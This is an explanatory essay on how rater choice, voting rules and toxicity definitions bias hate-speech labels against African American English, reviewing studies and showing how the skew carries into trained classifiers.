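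Outsiders rated posts about Black people as more toxic than Black raters did, but rated posts about Asian people as less toxic than Asian raters did. With three raters on each side, many disagreements must be noise, but noise wouldn't consistently make outsiders harsher about one group and more lenient about another. The higher ratings for posts about Black people are in the same direction as the bias in labelling AAE, although a language model wrote the posts and the study didn't test dialect. Outsiders might understand the language of a post about Black people but overrate its toxicity because they are anxious not to miss racism.

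Suvarna and colleagues also trained the same language model on different sets of labels and tested each version against insiders' labels. The model matched them 75.2% of the time after training on insiders' labels, 74.9% with everyone's labels combined and 72.3% with outsiders' labels. The test set had 669 posts, so the gap between the first two figures is about two posts. The comparison also favours training on insiders' labels, because the test treated those labels as the correct answers.

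### Raters' race and the n-word

The Measuring Hate Speech corpus is closer to the vocabulary of AAE. According to *Rating the Raters* (2026), it has 50,070 social media comments and 11,143 raters, who answered ten questions about each comment, from whether it was respectful to whether it called for genocide. The raters also gave their race, so researchers can compare how racial groups responded to the same word.

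Ramponi, Casula and Menini (2024), in *VARIATIONIST*, took the comments that raters had called hate speech and measured how closely "n\*ggas" was associated with that label for raters of each race. The association was weaker for Black raters than for most other groups, including white, Asian and Native American raters. We would expect this if Black raters more often recognise the friendly use of the word. But the analysis was a demonstration of a software tool, included no significance test, and didn't separate friendly uses from hostile ones.

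Yang (2024), in *Diagnosing Hate Speech Classification*, reported a statistically significant difference between Black raters and others for comments containing the n-word. Yang's method represents the words around the slur as numbers and checks whether those numbers vary with the rater's race. Yang acknowledges that the method can't show whether Black raters were harsher or more lenient. The difference could even arise because the two groups happened to rate different comments.

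How researchers group the raters matters too. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) analysed 44,813 ratings from this corpus and divided the raters into white people and people of colour, following *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022). This split is too coarse for questions about AAE because it puts Black raters together with Asian and Native American raters, who appear to respond to "n\*ggas" quite differently. The 2026 paper also warns against treating such differences as stable properties of racial groups, which is sensible advice for anyone setting recruitment quotas.

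### Asking raters to draw on their own experience

Raters may have relevant experience but not think of it while labelling posts. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) tested a way to remind them of it. Before labelling, 60 raters read a short story about a local dispute and discussed it with a chatbot, which asked them up to five questions about their lives. A language model turned their answers into a first-person account of at least 120 words, which they could reread while they worked. Another 44 raters labelled posts without this preparation.

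Each rater judged ten posts about immigration, religion or gender, but none about AAE. The researchers wrote the posts, which look harmless at first but might seem hostile to someone from the targeted group.

Raters who had talked to the chatbot gave an average harm rating of 3.12 out of 5, compared with 2.78 for the others (p = 0.029). They rated 25 of the 30 posts as more harmful than the others did. They also agreed with each other less (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.07 with the conversation and 0.11 without it). Munir and colleagues welcome this because they want labels that preserve a range of readings, but lower agreement is a drawback for a team that needs one label per post. The conversation also lengthened the typical session from about 44 minutes to 51.

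Half the study's raters had relevant experience, such as having migrated, and half did not. Selecting raters by background had no detectable effect on their harm ratings (p = 0.61), though asking them about their background did. With 52 people in each half, the study was probably too small to detect a difference between the halves of less than about half a standard deviation.

How this method would affect ratings of AAE is guesswork. The conversation might remind an AAE speaker how friends use "n\*gga", which should lower the rating of a harmless post. A rater who has never heard the dialect has no such experience to recall, and a conversation about prejudice might make that rater see more harm everywhere. The rise in harm ratings is reason enough to test the method on harmless AAE posts before adopting it.

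### Demographic quotas

A quota reserves some places for Black raters. It is the easiest option to run because recruitment companies already ask people their race. Goyal and colleagues had such a company keep the raters' personal details and pass on only pseudonymous ratings, which protects their privacy. A quota also brings in people whom anti-Black posts target. In the first study by Sap and colleagues, Black raters found those posts somewhat more offensive than white raters did (d = 0.30).

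The evidence that a quota helps with posts in AAE is weak. Neither of Sap and colleagues' studies found a reliable difference by race, probably in part because race doesn't measure knowledge of the dialect.

A quota that matches the population is too small to change many labels. About 13.4% of people in the United States are African American. If five raters are drawn at random from a pool with that share, the chance that none of them is African American is 0.866⁵, or 49%. The chance that at least three are, which is enough to decide a majority vote, is about 2%. A team that wants Black raters to influence the label has to assign them to particular posts. Sap and colleagues did this by giving every post two Black raters, though the other four raters could still outvote them.

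Assigning Black raters to the posts most likely to contain anti-Black abuse also exposes them to a lot of it. Goyal and colleagues limited this exposure by choosing only 30% of their comments from those that Perspective scored above 0.6 for toxicity.

### People who say they speak AAE

Recruiting raters by dialect suits the problem better than recruiting by race. It admits white and Latino people who grew up with AAE and doesn't assume that every Black applicant did. The team needs to ask applicants only a few questions, like the ones annotators answered for *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*.

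The main difficulty is finding enough raters who speak AAE. According to earlier work cited in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, people who don't speak AAE are over-represented on Mechanical Turk. A team may have to recruit through community organisations or universities, which can produce a group that is unusually educated or interested in language.

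Self-reports can also be wrong. Some speakers don't know the term "African American English" or think of the dialect as slang, and some applicants will claim to speak it to get the work. In the study by Munir and colleagues, raters' accounts of whether they had migrated matched the recruitment platform's records for 97 of 104 people, but whether someone has migrated is a much simpler fact than whether they speak a dialect. Giving applicants a long list of varieties of English and asking them to tick all those they grew up with would at least avoid revealing which answer gets the job.

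Raters who speak African American English are less likely to call a post offensive simply because they misunderstood it. But speakers disagree among themselves about slurs, so knowing the dialect doesn't settle every case.

### A dialect test

A test measures knowledge of the dialect directly. One question might ask whether Sue is still singing in "Sue BIN singing", and another might ask who "his ass" refers to in "I saw his ass yesterday". With ten questions and two choices for each, someone who guesses has about a 1% chance of getting nine or more right. Applicants of every race are judged by the same standard, and the results can correct for speakers who underrate their knowledge and outsiders who overrate theirs.

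For a test of AAE to be fair, speakers from several regions need to check the questions. Otherwise it will reward people who know one city's slang. Applicants can look up the answers or ask a chatbot, so the test needs a time limit and new examples. A linguistics student could pass without knowing what AAE speakers consider rude, so the test should include some questions about tone, such as whether a reply is teasing or hostile. It should accept more than one answer where speakers differ.

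A team could test every rater's familiarity with AAE, have them all rate the same AAE posts whatever their scores, and compare the ratings by test score within each racial group. If high scorers in every group called fewer harmless posts offensive, familiarity would be the likely reason, and future teams would know that the test was worth using. If the scores made no difference, teams could stop looking for AAE speakers and work on the instructions or the priming instead.

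### Trained experts

Experts can apply a detailed definition consistently and explain their decisions, but they need the right expertise. The three trained AAE speakers who worked with Deas and colleagues could judge dialect well. Experts on racism may know very little about AAE, and classifiers trained on activists' labels have still been biased. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* cites researchers who found similar biases in experts and crowd workers and therefore recommended better training for raters.

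Goyal and colleagues decided against experts because they are expensive and hard to find, but the expense may be the smaller obstacle. At the $22.50 an hour that Deas and colleagues paid, and assuming 30 seconds per tweet, three experts could each label 25,000 tweets for a total of about $14,000. But each would spend more than 200 hours reading abuse, and three people's habits would shape the whole dataset.

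Giving experts a smaller job is more practical. They could write the dialect test, label a few hundred AAE posts and explain the difficult ones. The team could then compare the crowd's ratings with the experts' to find raters who regularly mark harmless AAE as offensive.

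## Combining the ratings and deciding whose reading counts

Even carefully chosen raters disagree, so a team has to decide what to do when three people call a post offensive and two don't. Most teams take a majority vote. This can turn a modest gap in the ratings into a larger gap in the labels, even though it looks neutral.

### What majority vote does to a gap

In the 2019 priming experiment, 42.5% of the control group's ratings said that an AAE tweet could offend someone, compared with 33.1% among raters who saw the tweet's likely dialect. Treat each figure as the probability p that any one rater says "yes" to any one tweet, and suppose that five raters judge every tweet independently. A tweet gets a toxic label if at least three of them say "yes", which happens with probability

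10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The terms are the chances of exactly three, four and five "yes" answers. For the two groups they give

- control: 0.254 + 0.094 + 0.014 = 0.361
- dialect priming: 0.162 + 0.040 + 0.004 = 0.206

So about 36% of tweets get a toxic label without priming and about 21% with it. A gap of 9.4 percentage points between the ratings has become a gap of 15.5 points between the labels. Other voting rules have different effects:

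| Rule | Control | Dialect priming | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vote: share of "yes" ratings | 42.5% | 33.1% | 9.4 |
| At least one "yes" in five | 93.7% | 86.6% | 7.1 |
| At least three in five (majority) | 36.1% | 20.6% | 15.5 |
| At least four in five | 10.8% | 4.4% | 6.4 |

Majority vote widens a gap between dialects when raters are fairly evenly split, because one changed answer then often decides the label. With five raters, it widens small gaps if between about 24% and 76% of raters object to the posts, and narrows them outside that range. If 10% of raters object to posts in one dialect and 5% object to posts in another, a majority vote of five raters labels only 0.9% and 0.1% of the posts toxic, respectively.

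The least realistic assumption here is that all tweets have the same p. At the other extreme, if raters always agree, so that a tweet gets either five "yes" answers or none, majority vote leaves the gap at 9.4 points. If tweets range widely, from ones that hardly anyone minds to ones that nearly everyone does, the labelled shares might be 41% and 30%, a gap of 11 points. The true figure depends on how many tweets are close to the cutoff. Priming changes a tweet's label if it lowers the number of "yes" answers from three to two, but not from two to one. The experiment's published averages don't show how often either happened.

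Under majority vote, a few well-informed raters also have little influence. Suppose again that people who know AAE call 20% of harmless AAE posts offensive and others call 40% offensive. A majority vote among five raters who don't know AAE will then label 32% of the posts toxic. Replacing one of them with someone who knows the dialect lowers this to 25%, replacing three lowers it to 13%, and replacing all five lowers it to 6%.

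### Keeping all the ratings

A team can avoid majority vote by labelling each tweet with the share of raters who found it offensive. A tweet that two of five raters found offensive then gets a label of 0.4 instead of 0. Averaged over many tweets, these labels keep the gap at 9.4 points, however much the tweets differ from each other.

A classifier can learn from such labels directly. Training usually minimises a penalty called cross-entropy. If a share s of raters said "yes" and the classifier predicts a probability q, the penalty is

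−s log q − (1 − s) log(1 − q)

This is smallest when q equals s, so training pushes the prediction for this tweet towards 0.4. With the majority label, s is 0, so training pushes the prediction towards 0, as it would if nobody had objected.

Five ratings give only a rough estimate of how many raters would object to a tweet. If 42.5% of all possible raters would object, the share in a random five has a standard error of √(0.425 × 0.575/5) = 0.22, so one or three of the five could easily answer "yes". Averaging over thousands of tweets removes most of this sampling error, but not the mistakes that raters share. If four in five misread "his ass", the tweet gets a label of 0.8, which is hardly better than a majority verdict of "offensive".

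A platform that removes posts must still choose a cutoff, but it can first weigh the harm of each kind of error, whereas majority vote sets the cutoff at half without doing so. Suppose that wrongly removing a harmless post is twice as bad as leaving up a toxic one, and that the share of raters who object is a fair estimate of the chance that a post is toxic. Removal then makes sense only if more than two-thirds of raters object, which means at least four on a panel of five.

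### When is a label wrong?

Treating the share of raters who object to a post as the probability that it is toxic assumes that there is a right answer. Researchers and platforms define that answer in at least three ways, and the same label can be correct under one definition and wrong under another.

### Readers' reactions

One idea is that toxicity is something that happens to readers:

1. A post is toxic to the extent that it upsets the people who read it or drives them away.
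2. People know best whether a post upsets them.
3. A sample of raters can stand in for the readers.
4. So the correct label is whatever the raters report, as a majority or as a share.

If a toxicity label is meant to record how a platform's users would react to a post, it can be wrong only if the raters answered dishonestly or don't resemble those users. On this definition, raters who marked "I saw his ass yesterday" as offensive were correct if most users would find it offensive.

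This standard also requires a question about reactions. In the control group, raters said that an AAE tweet offended them personally in only 26.9% of ratings. By the simplified calculation above, a majority vote on personal offence would label 12% of the tweets toxic, compared with 36% for a vote on whether a tweet "could offend anyone". To answer the question about "anyone", raters have to guess how somebody else would react, which they may do badly.

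The first premise is the weak one. Readers can be upset because they have misunderstood a post, or because they dislike the way Black people talk. Their annoyance is real, but the author can prevent it only by writing in a different dialect. A defender of the standard could count only the reactions of the people the post was meant for, but that would change the standard, because the intended readers of a tweet between friends mostly talk as the author does.

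### What the post means in its author's community

That second standard looks at what the author was doing:

1. Whether a post is toxic depends on what its author does with the words, such as greeting a friend or insulting a stranger.
2. What words do depends on the conventions of a language variety.
3. People who speak the variety know its conventions better than outsiders.
4. So the correct label is the one that those speakers would give.

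This fits the linguistic evidence on AAE best. It explains how "his ass" could be harmless even if every rater in a large pool objected to it.

Fluent speakers' readings can settle a label only if the speakers agree, and knowing the dialect's conventions isn't always enough to interpret a post. The meaning of "n\*gga", for example, depends partly on who is talking, and a fluent speaker who sees only the text has to guess who that is, just as an outsider would.

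The standard also gives an awkward result when the author is white. A white teenager who uses the word to sound friendly has done nothing wrong if he is judged by the habits of his own friends. To avoid this, the standard has to specify that the conventions of the community that reclaimed the word apply to everyone who uses it.

### A written policy

Platforms tend to prefer a third standard:

1. A platform labels posts in order to enforce its rules.
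2. Users should be able to learn the rules in advance and get the same treatment for the same conduct.
3. Trained raters can apply a written definition whatever they personally feel about a post.
4. So a label is correct if it follows from the definition.

The wording of the definition then matters. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) gives the definitions behind the Davidson 2017 dataset. Hate speech expresses hatred towards a group or is meant to degrade or insult its members. Offensive language "contains offensive terms which are not necessarily inappropriate". So a rater who considers "n\*gga" an offensive term can correctly label a friendly greeting "offensive" without implying that anyone did anything wrong. The label does harm when somebody trains a classifier on it and uses that classifier to remove posts.

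Definitions also differ between datasets. *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) describes a tweet with a reclaimed n-word that is labelled "hateful", whereas similar tweets in the Davidson 2017 dataset are consistently labelled "offensive".

A policy can be unfair even if it is clear and raters apply it consistently. A ban on "n\*gga" applies to everyone but affects AAE speakers most, because they use the word far more often. This standard can't be used to identify that as a mistake, because it only measures whether labels follow the policy. The people who write the policy need another basis for judging it, such as the harm to readers or what the words mean to the people who use them.

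### One greeting from two authors

Suppose an AAE speaker writes "Wussup, n\*gga!" to a friend, and a white stranger sends the same words to a Black user.

| Standard | AAE speaker to a friend | White stranger to a Black user |
|---|---|---|
| Readers' reactions | Toxic if most raters object, though the friend wouldn't | The same label if raters see only the text; probably toxic if they know who wrote it |
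| Meaning in the author's community | Not toxic | Toxic by the conventions of AAE speakers; perhaps not by the stranger's own |
| Policy against the word | Toxic | Toxic |
| Policy against hostile uses | Not toxic | Toxic only with evidence of hostility |
| Policy against use by outsiders | Not toxic | Toxic |

The same word can be friendly from a member of a group and offensive from an outsider. A dataset that contains only text can't record this difference, because the posts are identical. A policy against the word avoids the problem but penalises group members who use it in a friendly way. A labelling team could instead store two labels for each post, one for an author inside the group and one for an outsider, but it would need to know which kind of author wrote the post before it could use either label.

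### The dispute over the "-a" form

Researchers have argued about whether raters should label "n\*gga" offensive. Davidson and colleagues attribute the view that raters never should to Waseem, Thorne and Bingel, in *Bridging the Gaps* (2018).

Davidson and colleagues replied in 2019 that the milder label was meant to avoid the worse error of some studies, which had counted the "-a" form as hate speech and produced many false alarms. They agreed that AAE speakers should not be penalised, but objected that the critics had avoided the harder cases and not explained how the relationship between two people should affect the label.

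Davidson and colleagues also defended the milder label with results from a classifier trained on the dataset. Among tweets containing "n\*gga", it marked 57.8% of those by AAE users as hate speech and 64.5% of those by users of white-aligned English. They took the lower figure for AAE users as a sign that the distinction between hateful and offensive language was working. However, the classifier marked nearly all the remaining tweets as offensive, so in total it labelled 99.6% of the tweets by AAE users and 99.2% of the others as either hateful or offensive.

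That result supports Waseem and colleagues, because the milder label moved friendly uses out of the worst category but left them in a toxic one. Khan (2021) makes a similar but broader argument in *It ain’t all good*, that automated moderation aims to keep online spaces sanitised and is built around some people's experiences at the expense of others who are often already marginalised.

"Never offensive" goes too far, though, if it covers every author. Users of white-aligned English wrote nearly half the tweets with the word in the 2019 comparison. Many of those uses were probably friendly or quotations, but some may have been attacks. Under a narrower rule, raters would need some sign of hostility besides the "-a" form, either in the post or in the conversation, to label a post toxic. This would address most of both sides' concerns. When raters see only the text, it would miss the white stranger's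 "Wussup, n\*gga!", but they could catch that only by labelling the friend's greeting toxic too.

Spelling doesn't settle every case either. Davidson and colleagues point out that a victim of abuse may repeat an insult containing the "-er" form to report it. They found the form in only 555 tweets by users of white-aligned English and 61 by AAE users, too few to test.

### Who may use the word

If the community's own conventions decide the matter, researchers can ask its members what those conventions are. Chance and Chang did this for Black Twitter, an informal network of Black users who share opinions and organise on the platform. In *Re-imagining Virtual Communities* (AIES, 2025), they surveyed twelve Black users aged 22 to 27 about the n-word as a reclaimed term.

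| Answer | Respondents |
|---|---|
| People in the group may use the word if they choose | 11 of 12 |
| I don't use it myself | 5 of 12 |
| Outsiders should never use it | 10 of 12 |
| I know an outsider who has used it | 7 of 12 |
| People shouldn't use it to refer to outsiders | 7 of 10 |

Chance and Chang acknowledge that twelve young people can't represent Black Twitter, but the answers show how much ratings can depend on the question. At least four respondents avoid the word themselves but think that others in the group may use it. They might say that a friendly post with the word bothers them but that a platform shouldn't remove it.

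The respondents also disagreed about who is in the group. They all thought the word belongs to Black people, but some included the whole African diaspora and others only African Americans, whose ancestors were the targets of the slur. Some answers referred to how many generations of a person's family had held US citizenship. A team that wants in-group raters would have to choose a definition of the group when it writes its recruitment form.

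Guessing an author's group from a post is risky even for an insider. Chance, who is Black and active on Black Twitter, at first assumed that tweets that spelled the word out came from outsiders and that community members would write it with an asterisk. She later called this assumption flawed, partly because it implied that community members never use the word hatefully.

Chance and Chang used the toxicity classifier Detoxify to score 1,695 tweets, each with the word uncensored and then censored with an asterisk. Censoring the word lowered the "identity attack" score by an average of 0.307 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of the three standards, only a policy against the exact spelling would justify a difference that large.

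The checklist for researchers advises against using majority vote by default and recommends considering the context and the reasons for combining answers before doing so. It also advises against inferring a user's race from dialect, which was done in the race-priming condition of the 2019 experiment.

### Black raters who disagree

The six Black raters in the April 2026 study by Chance and colleagues judged 100 real posts containing the n-word. They said a moderation model should report the post as hate speech in 145 of 599 answers (24%) if the author was Black, and in 325 of 598 (54%) if the author was an outsider.

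The raters wanted to report outsiders only about half the time, although ten of the survey's twelve respondents said that outsiders should never use the word. The samples are tiny, but the results are compatible, because people can think that somebody shouldn't have said a word without thinking that it was hate speech. One of the 100 posts reads "i hate being called a n\*gga", which would be odd to report as hate speech whoever wrote it.

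The raters disagreed most about outsiders, with a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.06. Their answers were split 325 to 273, so near-unanimity can't explain the low alpha. Some raters may have followed a blanket rule, such as always reporting an outsider, while others did the opposite. If three raters always said "yes" and three always said "no", alpha would be about −0.2. The raters would then be disagreeing mainly about the rule rather than the individual posts.

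The raters agreed somewhat more, though still poorly, on whether a use was derogatory (0.19). The instructions distinguished "derogatory", which concerns what the author expresses, from "offensive", which concerns the effect on the reader. This is close to the difference between the community standard and the reaction standard. They called the word derogatory in 276 of 600 answers, nearly twice as often as they wanted a Black author reported. Some of those uses may have been playful, because the instructions counted mock impoliteness as derogatory.

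The rule for combining the six answers also affected how closely Perspective appeared to match the raters. For posts by a supposed Black author, Chance and colleagues measured the distance between Perspective's verdicts and the raters' on a scale where 0 means the same mix of verdicts and 1 means no overlap. The distance was 0.27 when one "yes" was enough to count a post as hate speech, and 0.74 under majority vote.

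Chance and colleagues conclude that in-group raters alone can't produce a reliable set of labels, and that disagreement among them is meaningful and should not count as error. The first conclusion is well supported for the n-word. If a team hires six Black raters and takes a majority vote, the labels will depend on which six it hired.

The second conclusion is only partly convincing, since some of the disagreement probably came from missing knowledge. In the part of the study on the word "b\*tch", one rater took a tweet about wanting "a lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, while another thought it was nonsense. They gave the tweet opposite labels, and the first probably understood it better. The n-word posts posed similar problems. One was partly in Swahili, and at least one rater had grown up in Nigeria. Recruits were asked whether they were Black but not whether they spoke AAE, so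 the study provides little evidence of how much AAE speakers disagree with each other. The raters also had no training and were told to answer from their own experience.

Asking the same raters about the same posts a few weeks later would help separate careless answers from firm opinions. Giving them the missing references and the rest of the conversation would then show how many firm disagreements came from not knowing what a post was about.

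In-group raters can still correct outsiders' mistakes about what words mean. But Black users disagree about whether a platform should let a stranger write "Wussup, n\*gga!", which is a question about rules rather than meaning. For such posts, the team should publish each rater's answer, the exact question, and what raters knew about the author, so that a platform setting a cutoff can see that it is choosing between views.

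## Measuring how the labels carry into a trained classifier

Training pushes a classifier to reproduce its labels, including any skew against AAE, however the team combined the ratings. Two 2019 studies, by Sap and colleagues and by Davidson and colleagues, measured how much of that skew carries into the classifiers. On ordinary tweets, classifiers trained on the two main datasets marked AAE as toxic roughly twice as often as white-aligned English. Nobody had labelled those tweets, so the comparison can't show how many were wrongly marked as toxic.

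### How a classifier learns the skew

A logistic regression, the simple classifier that gives every word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a tweet and turns the total z into a probability q = 1/(1 + e^−z). Training changes each weight in proportion to the sum of (y − q) over the tweets containing that word, where y is 1 if raters labelled the tweet offensive and 0 if they didn't. The changes stop when this sum is zero for every word. At that point, the average probability for tweets containing a word equals the share of them that raters labelled offensive. (Most programs also penalise large weights, which makes the match approximate.)

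Suppose 200 training tweets contain "finna" (about to), and raters labelled 160 of them offensive, but the other words in those tweets, including the swearwords, predict only 140. Training accounts for the extra 20 by giving "finna" a positive weight, about 0.54 if the tweets are otherwise alike. That weight raises the score of a harmless tweet such as "finna go to bed" from 10% to 16%. If raters had labelled 140 of the tweets offensive, "finna" would have had no weight, and only swearwords would have raised the scores of tweets in AAE.

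Picking the most likely label for each tweet can widen the gap, much as majority vote does. If raters called 60% of some very similar tweets offensive, the classifier gives each one about a 60% probability of being offensive and marks them all offensive.

Sap and colleagues used a neural network that reads words in order, so in principle it could learn that "ass" means something different after "his". But it still learned from the same labels, and the team's preliminary trials with other classifiers led to the same findings.

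### False positives on labelled tweets

Sap and colleagues trained a separate classifier on each of the two main datasets and tested it on the 15% of that dataset's tweets they had held back.

| Training data | Measure | AAE | White-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson 2017 | Accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| Davidson 2017 | Not labelled offensive, but marked offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Davidson 2017 | Not labelled hate speech, but marked hate speech | 0.8% | 3.8% |
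| Davidson 2017 | Labelled toxic, but marked "neither" | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Founta 2018 | Accuracy | 81.4% | 82.7% |
| Founta 2018 | Not labelled abusive, but marked abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Founta 2018 | Not labelled hateful, but marked hateful | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Founta 2018 | Labelled toxic or spam, but marked "none" | 4.2% | 30.5% |

At these rates, the Founta 2018 classifier would mark as abusive 260 of every 1,000 AAE tweets that raters had not labelled abusive, compared with 45 of every 1,000 such tweets in white-aligned English. A platform that removed every tweet marked abusive would take down 215 more of these tweets per 1,000 in AAE than in white-aligned English.

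Among tweets labelled toxic or spam, the same classifier also marked 30.5% of those in white-aligned English as "none", compared with 4.2% of those in AAE.

Oddly, the Davidson 2017 classifier was more accurate on AAE than on white-aligned English. The reason is that raters had labelled almost all the AAE tweets offensive, so "offensive" was nearly always the expected answer. Sap and colleagues don't give the exact share, but the error rates imply it. Every wrong answer is a false positive for exactly one label, so the false positives must add up to the 5.7% of AAE tweets that the classifier got wrong. If x is the share of AAE tweets not labelled offensive, then

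0.463x + 0.018 ≈ 0.057, so x ≈ 0.084

The 0.018 covers tweets wrongly marked "hate speech" or "neither". So raters had labelled about 916 of every 1,000 AAE test tweets as offensive and 84 as something else. The classifier wrongly marked 39 of those 84 as offensive and made 18 other mistakes. A program that marked every AAE tweet as offensive would be 91.6% accurate and have a false positive rate of 100%.

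The 46.3% also comes from a small sample. The whole test set had about 3,700 tweets, so at most about 310 could have been AAE tweets without the "offensive" label. A sample of that size is enough to establish a gap as large as 37 percentage points, but the exact figure could easily be several points off.

Not all of those tweets were harmless, because "not offensive" includes tweets labelled hate speech. Classifying one of these as offensive rather than hate speech counts as a false positive. Hate speech makes up about a quarter of the non-offensive tweets in the dataset. Its share among the AAE tweets is probably higher, since tweets labelled hate speech had higher AAE scores on average than harmless ones.

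The raters' mistakes also distort the rate. They hide errors that the classifier shares with the raters, and they can create false positives. If raters missed an insult because they didn't know the dialect, a classifier that caught it would have its correct answer counted as a false positive. Hidden errors seem more common, given how often raters object to harmless swearing, but settling this would require new labels from AAE speakers.

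### Ordinary tweets and self-reported race

Tweets that researchers found by searching for slurs poorly represent what people usually write, so Sap and colleagues ran both classifiers on the large tweet collection used to build the dialect detector and on tweets by survey participants who had stated their race. The figures below are the average probability the classifiers gave each label.

| Label | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets | African American users | White users |
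|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive (Davidson 2017) | 38.7% | 18.5% | 20.0% | 13.5% |
| Abusive (Founta 2018) | 24.6% | 11.4% | 10.8% | 7.4% |

For both labels, the classifiers gave AAE tweets slightly more than twice the probability they gave white-aligned tweets. When tweets were compared by self-reported race, the ratio was about 1.5. A smaller ratio makes sense because many African American participants also tweet in mainstream English, which the classifiers are less likely to penalise.

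The result by race doesn't depend on the dialect detector, but the two groups may have tweeted about different things, so the ratio of 1.5 doesn't measure error.

The percentages are less trustworthy than the ratios. The Davidson 2017 classifier gave even white-aligned tweets an average 18.5% probability of being "offensive", which looks far too high for everyday Twitter. Raters had labelled 77% of the tweets in its training data offensive, which made the classifier more likely to predict that label.

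Perspective showed a similar pattern when Sap and colleagues tested it in December 2018. Its toxicity scores rose with a tweet's AAE score and fell with its white-aligned English score. The correlation with white-aligned English was −0.32 in the Davidson 2017 dataset, −0.34 in the Founta 2018 dataset and −0.10 in random tweets. The correlations with self-reported race were 0.042 for African American users and −0.046 for white users.

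The correlation of 0.042 is small partly because only 9% of the survey participants were African American, and a small group can't produce a large correlation unless it is very different from everyone else. If they also wrote 9% of the tweets, the average difference between their tweets and everyone else's was 0.042/√(0.09 × 0.91) = 0.15 standard deviations. A user would be unlikely to notice a gap this small in a single post, though it could add up over thousands of posts.

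### Five datasets and a simpler classifier

Davidson and colleagues covered more datasets, training a classifier on each of five collections of labelled tweets. They used a version of the word-weight method that also counts phrases of two or three words. They chose this method so that any bias would come from the training data, since more elaborate classifiers often start from language models with biases of their own.

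They then applied the classifiers to the tweets of users who mostly wrote AAE and users who mostly wrote white-aligned English. For each group, they drew 1,000 random samples of 1,000 tweets, recorded the share of tweets in each sample that a classifier gave each label, and averaged the shares across samples. This method, called bootstrap sampling, is used to estimate how much a figure would vary from sample to sample. The last two columns repeat the comparison using only tweets that contain a particular word.

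| Training data and label | AAE users | White-aligned users | Ratio | Ratio with "n\*gga" | Ratio with "b\*tch" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy 2016, sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.72 | 1.48 | 1.02 |
| Waseem 2016, sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 1.99 | 1.55 | 1.20 |
| Davidson 2017, hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.57 | 0.90 | 1.15 |
| Davidson 2017, offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.65 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| Golbeck and colleagues 2017, harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.40 | 1.10 | 1.09 |
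| Founta 2018, hateful | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.81 | 0.98 | 2.73 |
| Founta 2018, abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.24 | 1.30 | 0.96 |

The largest ratio was 2.65, for "offensive" in the Davidson 2017 dataset. The only label clearly applied less often to AAE users' tweets was "racist" in Waseem and Hovy's dataset. The classifier trained on that data marked 0.1% of AAE users' tweets as racist and 0.3% of the others. Most of the racist tweets in the dataset were anti-Muslim, so a classifier could learn little from it about anti-Black racism.

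The ratios are more informative here than statistical significance. Almost every difference was significant, but with a million draws per group (a thousand samples of 1,000 tweets), even trivial differences would be.

These percentages are not false positive rates, because the tweets had no toxicity labels. Some of the marks were no doubt correct, but certainly not all of them, since only 32% of the tweets that the Davidson 2017 classifier marked as hate speech in its own test data were labelled as hate speech.

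Feminist and anti-racism activists labelled the Waseem 2016 dataset, so it is a partial check on whether better-informed raters would solve the problem. The classifier trained on it still marked AAE users' tweets as sexist almost twice as often. Davidson and colleagues concluded that activists may have similar biases to crowd workers.

That is possible, but the result doesn't establish it. The activists labelled tweets that other people had collected by keyword, many of them about an Australian television show, and the two forms of the n-word appeared in only 14 tweets. The classifier had seen hardly any AAE labelled by activists. It could have learned from white users' tweets to treat a word like "b\*tch" as sexist, and then applied that to AAE, where friendly uses are more common.

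### Tweets that share a keyword

Most of the gaps shrink when both groups' tweets contain the same word, so word choice does cause much of the disparity. But some ratios shrink because the classifier flagged nearly every tweet containing the word, whoever wrote it. The Davidson 2017 classifier marked about 99% of tweets containing "b\*tch" as offensive in both groups, which gives a ratio of 1.00, but AAE users in this comparison used the word more than three times as often.

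The ratio of 0.90 for hate speech among tweets with "n\*gga" is a reversal that Davidson and colleagues had expected, because the word is more likely to be hostile when white users write it.

The result was different for the "hateful" label in the Founta 2018 dataset. Among tweets with "b\*tch", the classifier marked 7.4% of those by AAE users as hateful and 2.7% of the others, so the ratio grew from 1.81 to 2.73. This is probably because the classifier marked over 90% of tweets containing "n\*gga" as hateful, and AAE users are more likely to write both words in one tweet. Leaving out tweets that contain both words would be an easy way to check this.

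The published figures also allow an estimate of how much of the overall gap these two words explain. The Davidson 2017 classifier marked 17.3% of AAE users' tweets as offensive and 6.5% of the others, a gap of 10.8 percentage points. Multiplying how often each group used a word by how often the classifier marked those tweets offensive gives

- "n\*gga": 2.25% × 0.418 − 0.15% × 0.347 = 0.9 points
- "b\*tch": 1.7% × 0.988 − 0.5% × 0.991 = 1.2 points

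Together they account for at most about 2.1 points, or a fifth of the gap. The rest comes from other words. Some are surely swearwords like "ass", but Davidson and colleagues suspected that more innocuous features of AAE also contributed.

### Swearwords or grammar

In *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022) tried to identify the features responsible for the bias. They trained two classifiers based on BERT, a language model that reads each word in the context of its sentence, on the Davidson 2017 and Founta 2018 datasets. They ran both classifiers on 50,000 tweets with AAE scores of at least 0.9.

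To test the effect of swearing, the team replaced swearwords with milder words of similar meaning. A program chose the substitutes from words that appear in similar contexts. This produced about 6,000 pairs of original and reworded tweets.

| Training data and label | Original tweets | Reworded tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson 2017, offensive | 96.2% | 64.1% |
| Davidson 2017, hate speech | 2.5% | 1.9% |
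| Founta 2018, abusive | 67.8% | 51.0% |
| Founta 2018, hateful | 27.9% | 5.5% |

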